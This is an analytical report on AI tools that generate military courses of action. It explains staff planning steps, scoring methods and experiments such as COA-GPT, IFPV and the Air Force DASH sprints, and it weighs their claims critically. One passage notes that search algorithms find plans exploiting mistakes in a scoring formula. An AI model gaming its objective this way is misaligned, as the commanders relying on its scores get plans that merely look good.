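# AI-generated courses of action in military planning: decision support, decision-making and accountability

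## How a military staff turns a mission into a plan

Military planning turns a mission from a higher headquarters into orders that units can follow. A staff usually helps the commander by studying the ground, the enemy and the available forces, then drafting more than one way to carry out the mission. Each draft, called a course of action (COA), is complete in itself and states who does what, where, when and why. The commander then chooses among them.

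Armies are now trying out planning tools, software that generates, checks, scores or compares courses of action. These tools draw on data about terrain, weather and force structure (which units exist, what equipment they have, where they are and how ready they are). A tool counts as an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) if it uses AI to gather data and offer information or recommendations to a person with the authority to decide. One experimental example is COA-GPT, which the Army Research Laboratory took to a large US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's own news service, describes the hope of compressing planning "from days or hours to seconds". That is a goal rather than a measured result, and judging it requires knowing how staffs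 spend those days and hours.

### The seven steps

The US Army plans using the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) defines it as an iterative method for understanding the situation and the mission, developing a course of action, and producing a plan or order. The process has seven steps, which also appear in *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that the Army has since replaced.

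The first step is receipt of mission. Once alerted, staff officers collect the maps and the higher headquarters' order, work out how much time they have, and update their running estimates (each staff section's current list of facts and assumptions in its field).

In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, what forces are available and what stands in the way, then reduces the task to a mission statement that answers who, what, when, where and why. Much of this depends on a study of the terrain, the weather and the enemy's likely moves, which soldiers call intelligence preparation of the battlefield. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a South Korean design study, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn that if the staff misjudges the enemy at this stage, the resulting manoeuvre plans may miss their objectives. Errors from the early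 steps do more and more damage as planning goes on, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, and faster software at the later steps would not prevent that.

At the end of mission analysis, the staff briefs the commander, who approves the mission statement and the criteria for comparing options. The commander then issues a statement of intent and planning guidance. The commander's intent gives the purpose of the operation and the result wanted, typically in three to five sentences. Leaders two levels further down have to be able to understand it, because they will act on it when events depart from the plan. The planning guidance tells the staff which courses of action to look at and which ones the commander will not accept. A person therefore rules out some options before anyone has drafted them, and the staff knows which ones.

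In COA development, the staff drafts the options and assigns forces to them. In COA analysis, or war-gaming, officers play each option through against the enemy's likely responses to find where it fails. In COA comparison, they assess the remaining options against the criteria, often in a table called a decision matrix. At COA approval, the commander chooses one. Finally, the staff writes and distributes the orders and hands over to the people who will run the operation. Staffs sometimes go back to an earlier step when they learn something new.

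The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* gives almost the same list for US joint staffs, which plan for several armed services together. NATO planning also moves from mission analysis to competing options, then to a commander's decision and a written plan.

A planning tool that scores plans needs something like the criteria a military staff uses to compare options. U.S. Army staffs develop these criteria during mission analysis or take them from the commander's planning guidance. They do this before anyone analyses or compares the options, which removes one source of bias. Each criterion needs a name, a definition, a unit, a benchmark and a rule about which direction is better. One of the Army's samples is casualties over the whole operation, with a benchmark of 136, where fewer is better. "Number of tanks attacking at the decisive point" is a good criterion, but "number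 of platoons" is too vague because it doesn't specify which kinds of platoon count, or when and where. The criteria rarely matter equally, so the executive officer or the planning lead proposes weights and the commander adjusts them based on experience, which means the final scores in a decision matrix partly reflect their judgment of what matters most.

Relying on measurable criteria also leaves things out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, lists morale, leadership, cohesion and surprise among the factors that help decide battles but are hard to quantify. He cites Vietnam as a warning, because the Pentagon measured progress there by enemy dead and units inflated their figures to please superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective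 measure. Gallitelli still wants planners to use numbers, and cites work on 752 battles in which force ratios and casualty estimates proved useful. But he objects to treating them as a complete account of a battle, which is easy to do when the criteria have to be measurable.

### A brigade at a river

In an invented example, a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, must get two of its battalions across a river by 06:00. It could cross at any of three sites. Its bridging company needs four hours to build a bridge, and forecasters expect 20 mm of rain.

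Timing determines part of the plan. Work on the bridge has to start before 02:00, because the battalions also need time to drive over it. The rain can raise the river and soften the banks, and then four hours may not be enough.

The U.S. Army accepts a course of action as valid only if it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. The table lists one-line definitions of all five from the Marine Corps Association's planning aid, *Marine Corps Planning Web*, beside river plans that do not meet them.

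| Criterion | Meaning | A river plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Accomplishes the mission with the time, space and resources available | Bridging starts at 03:00, so the bridge opens at 07:00 |
| Acceptable | Is worth the cost | Both battalions cross on time, but the staff expects one of them to lose most of its soldiers |
| Suitable | Accomplishes the task and its purpose | Both battalions take up strong positions on the near bank and stay there |
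| Distinguishable | Differs from the other courses of action | Same site, same units and same order of crossing as another plan, ten minutes later |
| Complete | Addresses all the tasks | Both battalions cross, but no unit has the job of guarding the bridge |

A staff can test a plan's feasibility largely by arithmetic, once it has the right figures. To decide whether the plan is acceptable, someone must judge how many lives being across by 06:00 is worth, and two competent commanders could answer differently. The staff can check distinguishability only by comparing the plans with one another.

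Writers on AI planning often use a looser word, "viable", for a plan that someone has judged able to work with the forces, time and conditions given. The term is close to "feasible", but it does not cover whether the plan's losses and use of resources are acceptable, and it means little unless the reader knows who judged the plan and by what rule.

### Who contributes what

A staff officer prepares analysis, plans and orders for a commander but does not hold the commander's authority. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff members track information in their own field, assess how it affects the courses of action and use it in their recommendations.

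The operations officer usually leads the planning and combines the staff's work into one plan. For the river crossing, this includes proposing which battalion goes first and at which site. The intelligence officer estimates where the enemy is watching, how he will react when he sees a bridge going in, and how the rain will affect the approach roads. The engineer provides the four-hour figure and also has to know whether the banks at each site will bear heavy vehicles.

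The logistics officer works out whether the force can keep going once it is across. In a U.S. Army example, a brigade holds 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff should therefore ask for 400,000 gallons more and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel arrives late. The staff's work is to get from the fuel total, which is a database entry, to the 24-hour estimate and the recommendations. The legal officer advises whether the plan's targets, weapons and treatment of civilians comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

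The commander decides the mission statement, the result the operation should achieve, which options to rule out, how much weight to give each criterion and how much risk to accept. At step six, the commander also chooses which course of action becomes the order.

Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduces an Army handbook meant to reverse "negative MDMP trends" that observers had seen in training exercises. Kuczynski insists that the process needs the commander's involvement and a staff that has mastered it. Any fair test of a planning tool should therefore compare it with real staffs, including tired and undertrained ones.

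### People who never see the river

When a staff uses a planning tool, other people also shape the plan, most of them far from the headquarters. The programme owner is the official or office answerable for buying, testing, fielding and updating the tool. The vendor is the company that builds it or supplies parts of it. Testers check whether the tool does what the programme owner and the vendor claim, before it reaches a headquarters and again after changes. The data owner is the organisation answerable for keeping a dataset correct and current, such as a mapping agency that records how steep river banks are.

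DVIDS identifies Amar Marathe of the Army Research Laboratory as the programme manager for COA-GPT and Hyssos Tech as the industry partner behind its interface, which lets officers direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Data may be the harder part. Pfaff and Hickey (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*, stress that AI for joint planning depends on clean, structured data, and that military data comes in varying formats and at different levels of classification. If the record for one crossing site is out of date, a tool that relies on it will plan for a bank that no longer exists, and the brigade may have no reason to suspect the error.

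With this many people involved, three terms need fixed meanings. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly. Accountability is the duty to explain how a task was done and to bear the consequences if it was done badly. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or compensation order from a court or tribunal. The engineer is responsible for getting the bridging time right. The person who must explain to an inquiry why the bridge opened late, and who may lose a command over it, is accountable. The same person can be both responsible and accountable, and a person can be either without being legally liable.

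Many of the newer tools contain a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. When a user types a request, the model writes a reply one small piece of text (a "token") at a time. It can write a river-crossing order that reads like a good officer's work, but prediction alone does not check that a bridge takes four hours. For that, the developers have to connect the model to a map, a calculator or a set of rules. The US Army's staff college has begun to teach officers how these models work. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) reports that 130 students took the college's new 48-hour elective, and that nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of using AI in an operational environment. These officers had chosen the course, so the figure may not hold for their colleagues, but it suggests that many of the people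 who will have to check a tool's plans are new to the technology.

If the brigade had such a tool, it might produce 200 candidate plans for the crossing, discard 150 for breaking its rules, score the other 50, and show the commander three. This first step, in which the tool discards plans before any person sees them, is called pruning. The brigade's staff may not have written the rules it follows.

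## How planning tools produce courses of action

A tool drafts the 200 plans for the river crossing from data, then discards 150 of them. It takes much the same information about terrain, weather and units that a staff collects by hand, converts it into numbers, combines the numbers into plans, tests the plans and ranks those that pass. Several of the best-known tools skip some of these steps.

### Turning ground, weather and units into numbers

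To plan a route, software needs an estimate of how long a particular vehicle takes to cross each kind of terrain, such as a wood, a slope or a track. Developers usually divide the map into small squares and give each one a value for how hard it is to cross, such as the minutes a tank needs. A square of road might take one minute and a square of ploughed field four. A bank too steep to climb gets an infinite value, so no route can use it. A route-finding program then adds up the values along the possible paths and returns the path with the lowest total, much as a car's navigation system does with streets. Infantry can use a footpath that a bridging truck cannot, so each type of unit needs its own map of these values.

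Planning software can weigh danger as well as time when it compares routes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a live route map for ammunition deliveries that would combine data on mobility, obstacles and a convoy's chances of surviving the trip. Suppose the software treats ten minutes of detour as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing a vehicle. It may then rank a long route behind a ridge first. Somebody has to choose that ratio, which affects every later plan but isn't shown in any of them.

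The rain forecast for the brigade might increase the time needed to cross the ploughed field from four minutes to ten and make the softest bank unusable. Because the ground gets worse through the night, the tool needs a map of travel times for each hour. Weather also affects sensors and weapons. Low cloud hides a bridge site from a drone's camera but has little effect on radar, and strong wind can ground small drones on both sides. A forecast of 20 mm of rain can turn out to be 10 or 35. Software that uses only the forecast figure plans for a single river level, unless someone tells it to try others.

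Planning tools represent each unit as a row in a table, with at least an identification number, a type, a side and a position. A more useful row also includes what the unit can do and what limits it, such as the bridging company's four hours or an artillery battery's range and remaining shells.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two military processes, ammunition resupply and air mission planning, and concluded that access to data is a bigger obstacle in them than writing the software. Individual units hold much of the data in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit lays out differently. Units also send up regular logistics reports on their stocks, consumption rates and needs for the next 24 to 72 hours, but those reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A river-crossing plan needs the same figures for fuel and shells.

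### From 200 drafts to three

Planning tools generate courses of action mostly by combining choices. With three sites, two orders of crossing and eight possible start times for the bridge, the brigade has 48 plans. Four ways of guarding the bridge bring the total to 192. Many of these are nearly identical, so the tool also needs to check that the plans it presents are distinguishable, or the commander will get three versions of one plan. Real operations involve too many choices for any computer to list every combination, and planning methods differ mainly in how they avoid listing them all.

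The tool next checks each draft against rules. For example, if a hard rule requires bridging to start before 02:00, a plan that starts it at 03:00 breaks the rule. Some tools would delete that plan. Others would send it back for repair with a note of what is wrong, and the same plan with a 01:30 start might be the best option. The choice between deleting and repairing therefore affects which plans reach the shortlist.

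A simulator then tests the plans that pass. This program moves the units step by step and works out who sees, shoots at and hits whom. Chance decides many of these events, so developers run each plan many times with different random numbers, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. If both battalions get across the river on time in 80 runs out of 100, the tool reports a success rate of 80 percent. This rate applies to the real crossing only as far as the movement costs, the unit data and the simulated enemy are right.

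The tool then scores the plans and displays the best few, usually as arrows on a map with a short written summary. This display may be the only part of the process the commander sees.

### The weighted score

The simplest way to rank plans is to give each one a number for every criterion, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here S is the plan's score, each x is how well the plan does on one criterion, and each w is how much that criterion counts. The criteria come in different units (minutes, casualties, gallons), so the tool first converts them to a common scale, often from 0 for the worst acceptable result to 1 for the best. For casualties, where fewer is better, the scale runs backwards. Three invented plans for the brigade, one for each site, might come out like this:

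| Plan | Time to spare (weight 0.5) | Soldiers kept safe (weight 0.3) | Fuel left over (weight 0.2) | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Site B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Site C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

Site A ranks first because time counts for half of the score. If the weights for time and safety were swapped, Site B would rank first with 0.72.

A plan's score depends on the scale used for each criterion as well as on the weights. If the scale for casualties runs from 0 to 100, a difference of 20 soldiers changes x by 0.2. If it runs from 0 to 200, the same difference changes x by only 0.1, which has the same effect as halving the weight. A sum also lets good results on some criteria make up for a terrible result on another, so anything the commander is not willing to trade away, such as compliance with the law of armed conflict, has to be a hard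 rule instead.

In a staff, the commander makes the final decision on the weights. With software, more people can set them. A vendor can ship default weights, a programme owner can lock them for every brigade, and the officer using the tool may be able to change them with a slider. Some tools have no visible weights because the preferences were built in when the developers trained the software.

### Rules, evolution and trial battles

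The oldest planning tools follow rules that experts wrote. In their review of earlier work, Park and colleagues describe expert systems for judging a military situation that used one body of knowledge to find the relevant hypotheses and another to assess each alternative. Other programs looked up similar past cases. Some simulations of small units even included leadership, morale and training, although someone had to assign morale a numerical value. An officer can read the rules and see why a rule-based tool reached its result, which is a large advantage in an organisation that has to justify its orders. However, these tools cannot handle situations that the experts did not foresee. Genetic algorithms, which are also an older technique, search more widely. The program scores a batch of random plans, keeps the best and combines their parts, such as the crossing site from one plan and the start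 time from another. It then makes a few random changes and repeats the cycle for many generations. This method needs no theory of good tactics, but it will find whatever plans the scoring formula rewards, including those that exploit a mistake in the formula.

Reinforcement learning does the searching during training. A program plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives points for good outcomes and gradually learns which actions earn them. The person who designs the scoring decides how much each outcome counts, and a commander who cares more about casualties than the designer cannot change that without retraining the program. The number of options is also a problem, since every unit can do many things at every moment. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, reduced that number by combining the learning program with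 symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit concepts and rules that people can read. They wrote a small language for describing military actions and observations, and the program learned to choose among its terms instead of among raw movements. They tested it in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with added sea, undersea and support functions. A simplified stand-in for the simulation ran about 10,000 times faster than real time, and people could interpret the resulting plans.

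Large language models need no trial battles for a new mission and can return a plan in seconds. But *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can order physically impossible manoeuvres, give one unit conflicting tasks, or use ammunition that isn't available. For this reason, it pairs a language-model planner with separate checking software. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine that draws on experiments at the US Army War College, staffs of AI agents built only on language models are unlikely to suit higher-level planning in the near term.

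### COA-GPT: a language model in a war game

The first published version of *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) shows how little a language model needs to write a plan. It used two GPT-4 models from OpenAI, one for text and one that also accepts images. Both are long out of date, so the results are only of historical interest. But the paper includes the instructions given to the models, which lets readers follow the whole process from instructions to plan.

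Their scenario is also a river crossing, but the bridges are already standing. An American task force of 16 units, mostly tanks, must cross from the west bank to the east, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The model received the mission in one sentence. A few more sentences described a river running from north to south and four bridges across it, with the coordinates of their exits. A list gave every unit's number, type, side and position. The version for images also received a satellite picture with the forces drawn on it. The inputs did not include weather, movement costs or fuel.

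The prompt gave the model the role of a commander's assistant and two commands to use: move a unit to a point, fighting whatever it met on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The prompt also contained a few lines of doctrine, little more than the names of the standard forms of attack and defence. It defined a complete plan as one that gives every friendly unit a command. The Army means much more by "complete", since a plan can give every unit something to do and still leave an essential task undone. The model also had to explain why its plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. It was therefore justifying its own work, and the only independent test was the simulation that followed.

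The answer had to be in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with a name, an overview and one command per unit. A translation program turned the commands into moves in the game. The sample answer in the prompt uses a "move" command that is not on the permitted list, and its command for an aircraft carries the number of an infantry unit. An officer who saw only the finished map would not see such errors.

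The simulator was again StarCraft II, with game units altered to represent real ones. Software controlled the enemy units, which took up fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at anything in range, while one aircraft flew a set patrol. Each of COA-GPT's units received one command at the start and followed it to the end.

A person could ask for changes to a plan before the battle. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two pieces of feedback. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy aircraft. The second sent only the scout to the northernmost bridge and split most of the remaining force against the two enemy artillery units. Scores rose on average and became more consistent. Because a person supplied these good tactical ideas, the gain shows that the model can carry out corrections but gives little evidence about whether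 it could have thought of them itself.

The scoring rule added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. Losing a tank company to destroy an enemy infantry company therefore left the score unchanged. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text version beat the earlier reinforcement-learning programs on average, and the best version with feedback came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's mean score. But COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods, while destroying about as many of the enemy's. Its lead over the older programs must therefore have come from the points for bridges. A commander who cared most about casualties might have ranked the methods differently.

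Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the single command at the start may explain the losses, because the human player and the learning programs could react throughout the battle. That seems plausible, though a real plan also has to work for some time without changes from the planner. COA-GPT was clearly faster. The strongest of the older programs needed 112,000 simulated battles of training and would have to be retrained for a new map or set of forces, whereas COA-GPT could produce a new plan within seconds of a new prompt.

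By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a testbed whose components researchers could swap without rebuilding the whole system. The 2024 scores therefore belong to a particular combination of model, prompt and game, and may not apply to what soldiers used in 2026. The Army Research Laboratory has worked on the project with the Army's command-and-control developers for more than four years, and regularly runs experiments with soldiers to find misunderstandings between people and the software. In July the system went to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6, which the laboratory's release describes as the Army's largest experiment. The release came out during the exercise and contains no results. One question it lists for later work is how generative AI changes the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs.

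### IFPV: one part proposes, another attacks

IFPV, which a group at Zhengzhou University in China published in May 2026, divides the work that COA-GPT left to a single model. A Pathfinder looks for routes that avoid the enemy's defences. An Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each route. A Planner turns the best material into a timed sequence of actions for every aircraft. A Validator then checks the plan against fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If the plan breaks a rule, the Validator reports the violation to the Planner, which repairs and resubmits the plan.

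A plan can obey the rules and still be bad, so Huang and colleagues also built an opponent to test it. They trained a small language model on records of simulated battles until it could predict where the attacking aircraft would go next. The training counted errors about bombers more heavily than errors about fighters. During a test, the opponent uses its predictions to move its defences and direct its fire. The attackers must follow a fixed plan, so the losses reflect the plan rather than improvisation during the battle.

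The simulation is a long way from a brigade at a river. Bombers try to destroy one command centre on a flat, two-dimensional map, fighters protect them, and missile units and patrols defend it. A run lasts at most 20 seconds on the simulator's clock. Distance affects every shot through a simple formula:

p = p₀ × (α + β(1 − d/R)), where α + β = 1

The basic chance of a hit is p₀, the distance to the target is d and the weapon's maximum range is R. With invented values of 0.8 for p₀ and 0.5 for both α and β, the chance of a hit is 0.8 at point-blank range, 0.6 at half the maximum range, 0.4 at maximum range and zero beyond it. Fighters can also briefly suppress a defending unit, so that it fires more slowly and less accurately, and the bombers can take advantage of this.

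After many runs, the software calculates a plan quality score as a weighted sum. It multiplies the success rate by a weight, then subtracts one weighted figure for lost aircraft and ammunition and another for how far the aircraft strayed from the planned path. A commander could reasonably ask why straying from the plan should count against a mission that succeeded.

IFPV's planner succeeded in 86 percent of missions, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. This is a gain of 14 percentage points, or 19.4 percent in relative terms. The planner also lost fewer aircraft, 1.33 on average compared with 2.28. Both results come from tests against a weaker opponent, "No_Brain", that lacks the trained prediction model. Against the stronger opponent, the planner succeeded in 61 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,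 the best of the general-purpose models tested, although Gemini lost slightly fewer aircraft. The tests against the two opponents used different set-ups, so the fall from 86 to 61 percent does not measure how much harder the second opponent is, but it does show that a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the enemy.

Huang and colleagues also claim that the trained opponent raises the "suppression rate", the share of runs in which the plan fails, by 31.8 percent compared with a rule-based opponent. Their detailed results for four general-purpose models show a smaller effect. The average failure rate across the eight settings with results for both opponents rises from about 66 to 71.5 percent, a relative increase of 8 percent.

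In what may be the most useful experiment, the researchers removed parts of the planner. The success rate fell from 86 percent to 73 percent without the Planner component, to 77 percent without the Analyst, and to 65 percent without Pathfinder, which was lower than the rate for the single language model alone. Finding good routes apparently contributed more than any other step, which fits the idea that language models need the most help with geometry.

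IFPV also uses a language model to rank plans from their descriptions before simulation, scoring qualities such as smooth routes and avoidance of threats from 1 to 5. For seven sample plans, this ranking matched the simulator's for the best and worst plans but not for those in between. A tool that kept only the model's top four would have discarded Plan 5, which came fourth in the simulator, and kept Plan 2, which came sixth. Human experts' rankings were closer to the simulator's. The simulator ranked Plan 7 last because it flew into crossfire, yet a table elsewhere in the paper gives a Plan 7 the highest success rate of seven plans against the same opponent. If the two are the same plan, these results are hard to reconcile.

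### Prototypes, demonstrations and a system in service

Thunderforge deals with plans for whole theatres of war. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, picked the San Francisco company Scale AI to lead the project, which Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes as a prototype. It combines Scale AI's agentic applications, which carry out a chain of steps by themselves and call other software as they go, with a software platform from the arms company Anduril and a large language model from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. MeriTalk reported that the intended uses include developing campaigns and dividing resources across a theatre.

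The Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said that it was already using a language model to assess courses of action, which he called "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". The command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. The report describes people writing the war plan and AI agents criticising it, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, to find weaknesses the planners overlooked, whereas in IFPV software does both the writing and the criticism.

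The project was still at an early stage then, and its planned connections to internal databases and the Pentagon's own simulations had not yet been made. Scale AI, which sells agentic systems, promises that they will run "millions of physics-based simulations" to find the plan with the best chance of victory, but it is describing fully developed systems.

Palantir, an American company that supplies data software to the armed forces, has demonstrated its Artificial Intelligence Platform several times. In one demonstration, an operator watching Eastern Europe gets an alert that military equipment is gathering in a field 30 km from friendly forces. The operator types questions about enemy units in the region, requests new satellite images and, according to AI News, asks the software to "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment". NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots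 For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which relays reporting by Wired, describes a similar demonstration. The chatbot suggests that the equipment may belong to an armoured battalion, and the analyst can send a drone for a closer look. The options include an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst can forward them to a commander for approval. The software analyses the battlefield, works out routes for the troops and assigns jammers to disrupt enemy communications only after the commander has chosen.

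This order of events is odd, because an Army staff studies the ground and tests each option before the commander chooses. The staff does this first because a ground team is an option only if it has a usable route to the target. "Airstrike, artillery or ground team" is closer to a list of means than to three courses of action, which would have to include who goes, when and by what route. The real product may do more than the demonstration shows, but companies write demonstrations to display functions, and these don't show how often the software is wrong about the armoured battalion.

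The language model inside such a product can also change for reasons unrelated to planning. The demonstrations that NDTV describes use Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its models. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If a programme owner has to replace the model, the interface may look the same to the brigade's staff even though a different model is generating the plans.

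Armed forces already use AI decision-support systems in real operations. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which mainly helps staffs find targets and match them with weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that its first trial with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people in the corps could use it to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. Once a person approves a target, Maven can automatically send the firing order to the artillery.

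Choosing a target and a gun is a much narrower task than planning a brigade's river crossing. *Beyond Targeting* comes closest to a wider plan when it proposes extending Maven to keep an ammunition order constantly up to date, ready for a commander to check and send, but this extension does not exist yet. COA-GPT and IFPV are experiments, and Thunderforge was a prototype under test in mid-2025. Armies may be using more than they have made public. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, write that security restrictions make the maturity of these systems hard to judge.

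## How good the generated plans are

A good planning tool is fast, offers enough options, produces viable plans and fits them to the commander's intent. A tool can meet three of these criteria and still be useless. Suppose it gives a brigade ten plans in a minute, all of which would get both battalions across the river by 06:00. If the commander wants them across to attack at dawn, but every plan leaves them on the far bank without ammunition, none of the plans fits the commander's intent.

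Most of the published figures are about how fast systems generate plans and how many they produce, perhaps because these can simply be timed and counted. Someone has to judge whether a plan is viable, and judging whether it fits the commander's intent also requires knowing what the commander meant.

### Three sprints in Las Vegas

Some of the most detailed public comparisons between planning tools and people come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each tested software for one kind of decision. The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* explains that they first worked through a scenario with their usual tools to give the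 Air Force a baseline. Companies then wrote their software and tried it with the battle managers in similar scenarios. Because the baseline came first, some of the later improvement could be due to practice.

In DASH-1, US and Canadian personnel worked on problems ranging from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that with the software they decided seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said the software made about as many errors as people did.

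DASH-2, held in July 2025, dealt with a task called "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a known target. Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers took part, according to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the experiment for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The battle managers could choose from Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft, and several found the unfamiliar options difficult. For each task, the software gave them a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons.

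Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) called the tools 400 times faster, based on the time per plan, which fell from 320 seconds to 0.8. The wait for a full set of options fell by a factor of only 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, "sixteen-fold". His number may include the time people spent reading and choosing, which matters to a commander waiting for a decision.

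As with Maven, the task was also much narrower than planning a brigade's river crossing.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so in practice people see only the top-ranked solutions. Ohlund said that the tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent, but neither he nor Henley reports a test of whether a commander would have agreed with the ranking.

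Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such a sensor detects heat, which cloud can block. The weapon might suit the target on a clear day, so an officer has to know both the sensor and the forecast to see the problem. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks.

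The software proposes some bad plans, but so do people, and Henley says the two are equally accurate. A single correction to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

### 97 percent against 48

DASH-3, held in September 2025, came closer to full planning. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Henley reports these initial results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* and quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools were up to 90 percent faster and took less than a minute.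 Those two claims don't quite match, because 90 percent off 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes.

The score is the share of plans that the Air Force's evaluators accepted as viable and tactically valid. Henley does not say what criteria they used, how many plans they judged, or whether they knew which plans came from software. A plan they accepted might therefore still fail one of the Army's five tests, such as whether its losses are acceptable.

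Ohlund himself gave many of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance, and the people forgot parts of it under pressure.

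The company behind the 97 percent tool had prepared the briefing material by putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into something its software could use. A brigade whose logistics reports arrive late and in different layouts could not count on the same result. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

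Luck can also inflate the best score among several tools. Suppose that six tools each produce viable plans 90 percent of the time, and that evaluators judge 30 plans from each. There is about a 70 percent chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right, and 29 out of 30 is 97 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the other tools' scores matter, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives those scores. The people's 48 percent appears to be an overall figure rather than the score of their best team.

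The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield. The 97 percent figure is therefore little evidence that the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud.

The result is still relevant to a real war, where staffs will be tired and face unfamiliar problems, and software that retains every page of a briefing could help them a great deal. But the 48 percent baseline is for people under those conditions, and a practised staff doing familiar work might score much higher. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

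### The rounds since then

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes MASH, a May 2026 Air Force experiment that chained together three kinds of software. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to that action, and the third added the supporting forces the plan would need. One battle manager said that a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software it could finish five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice.

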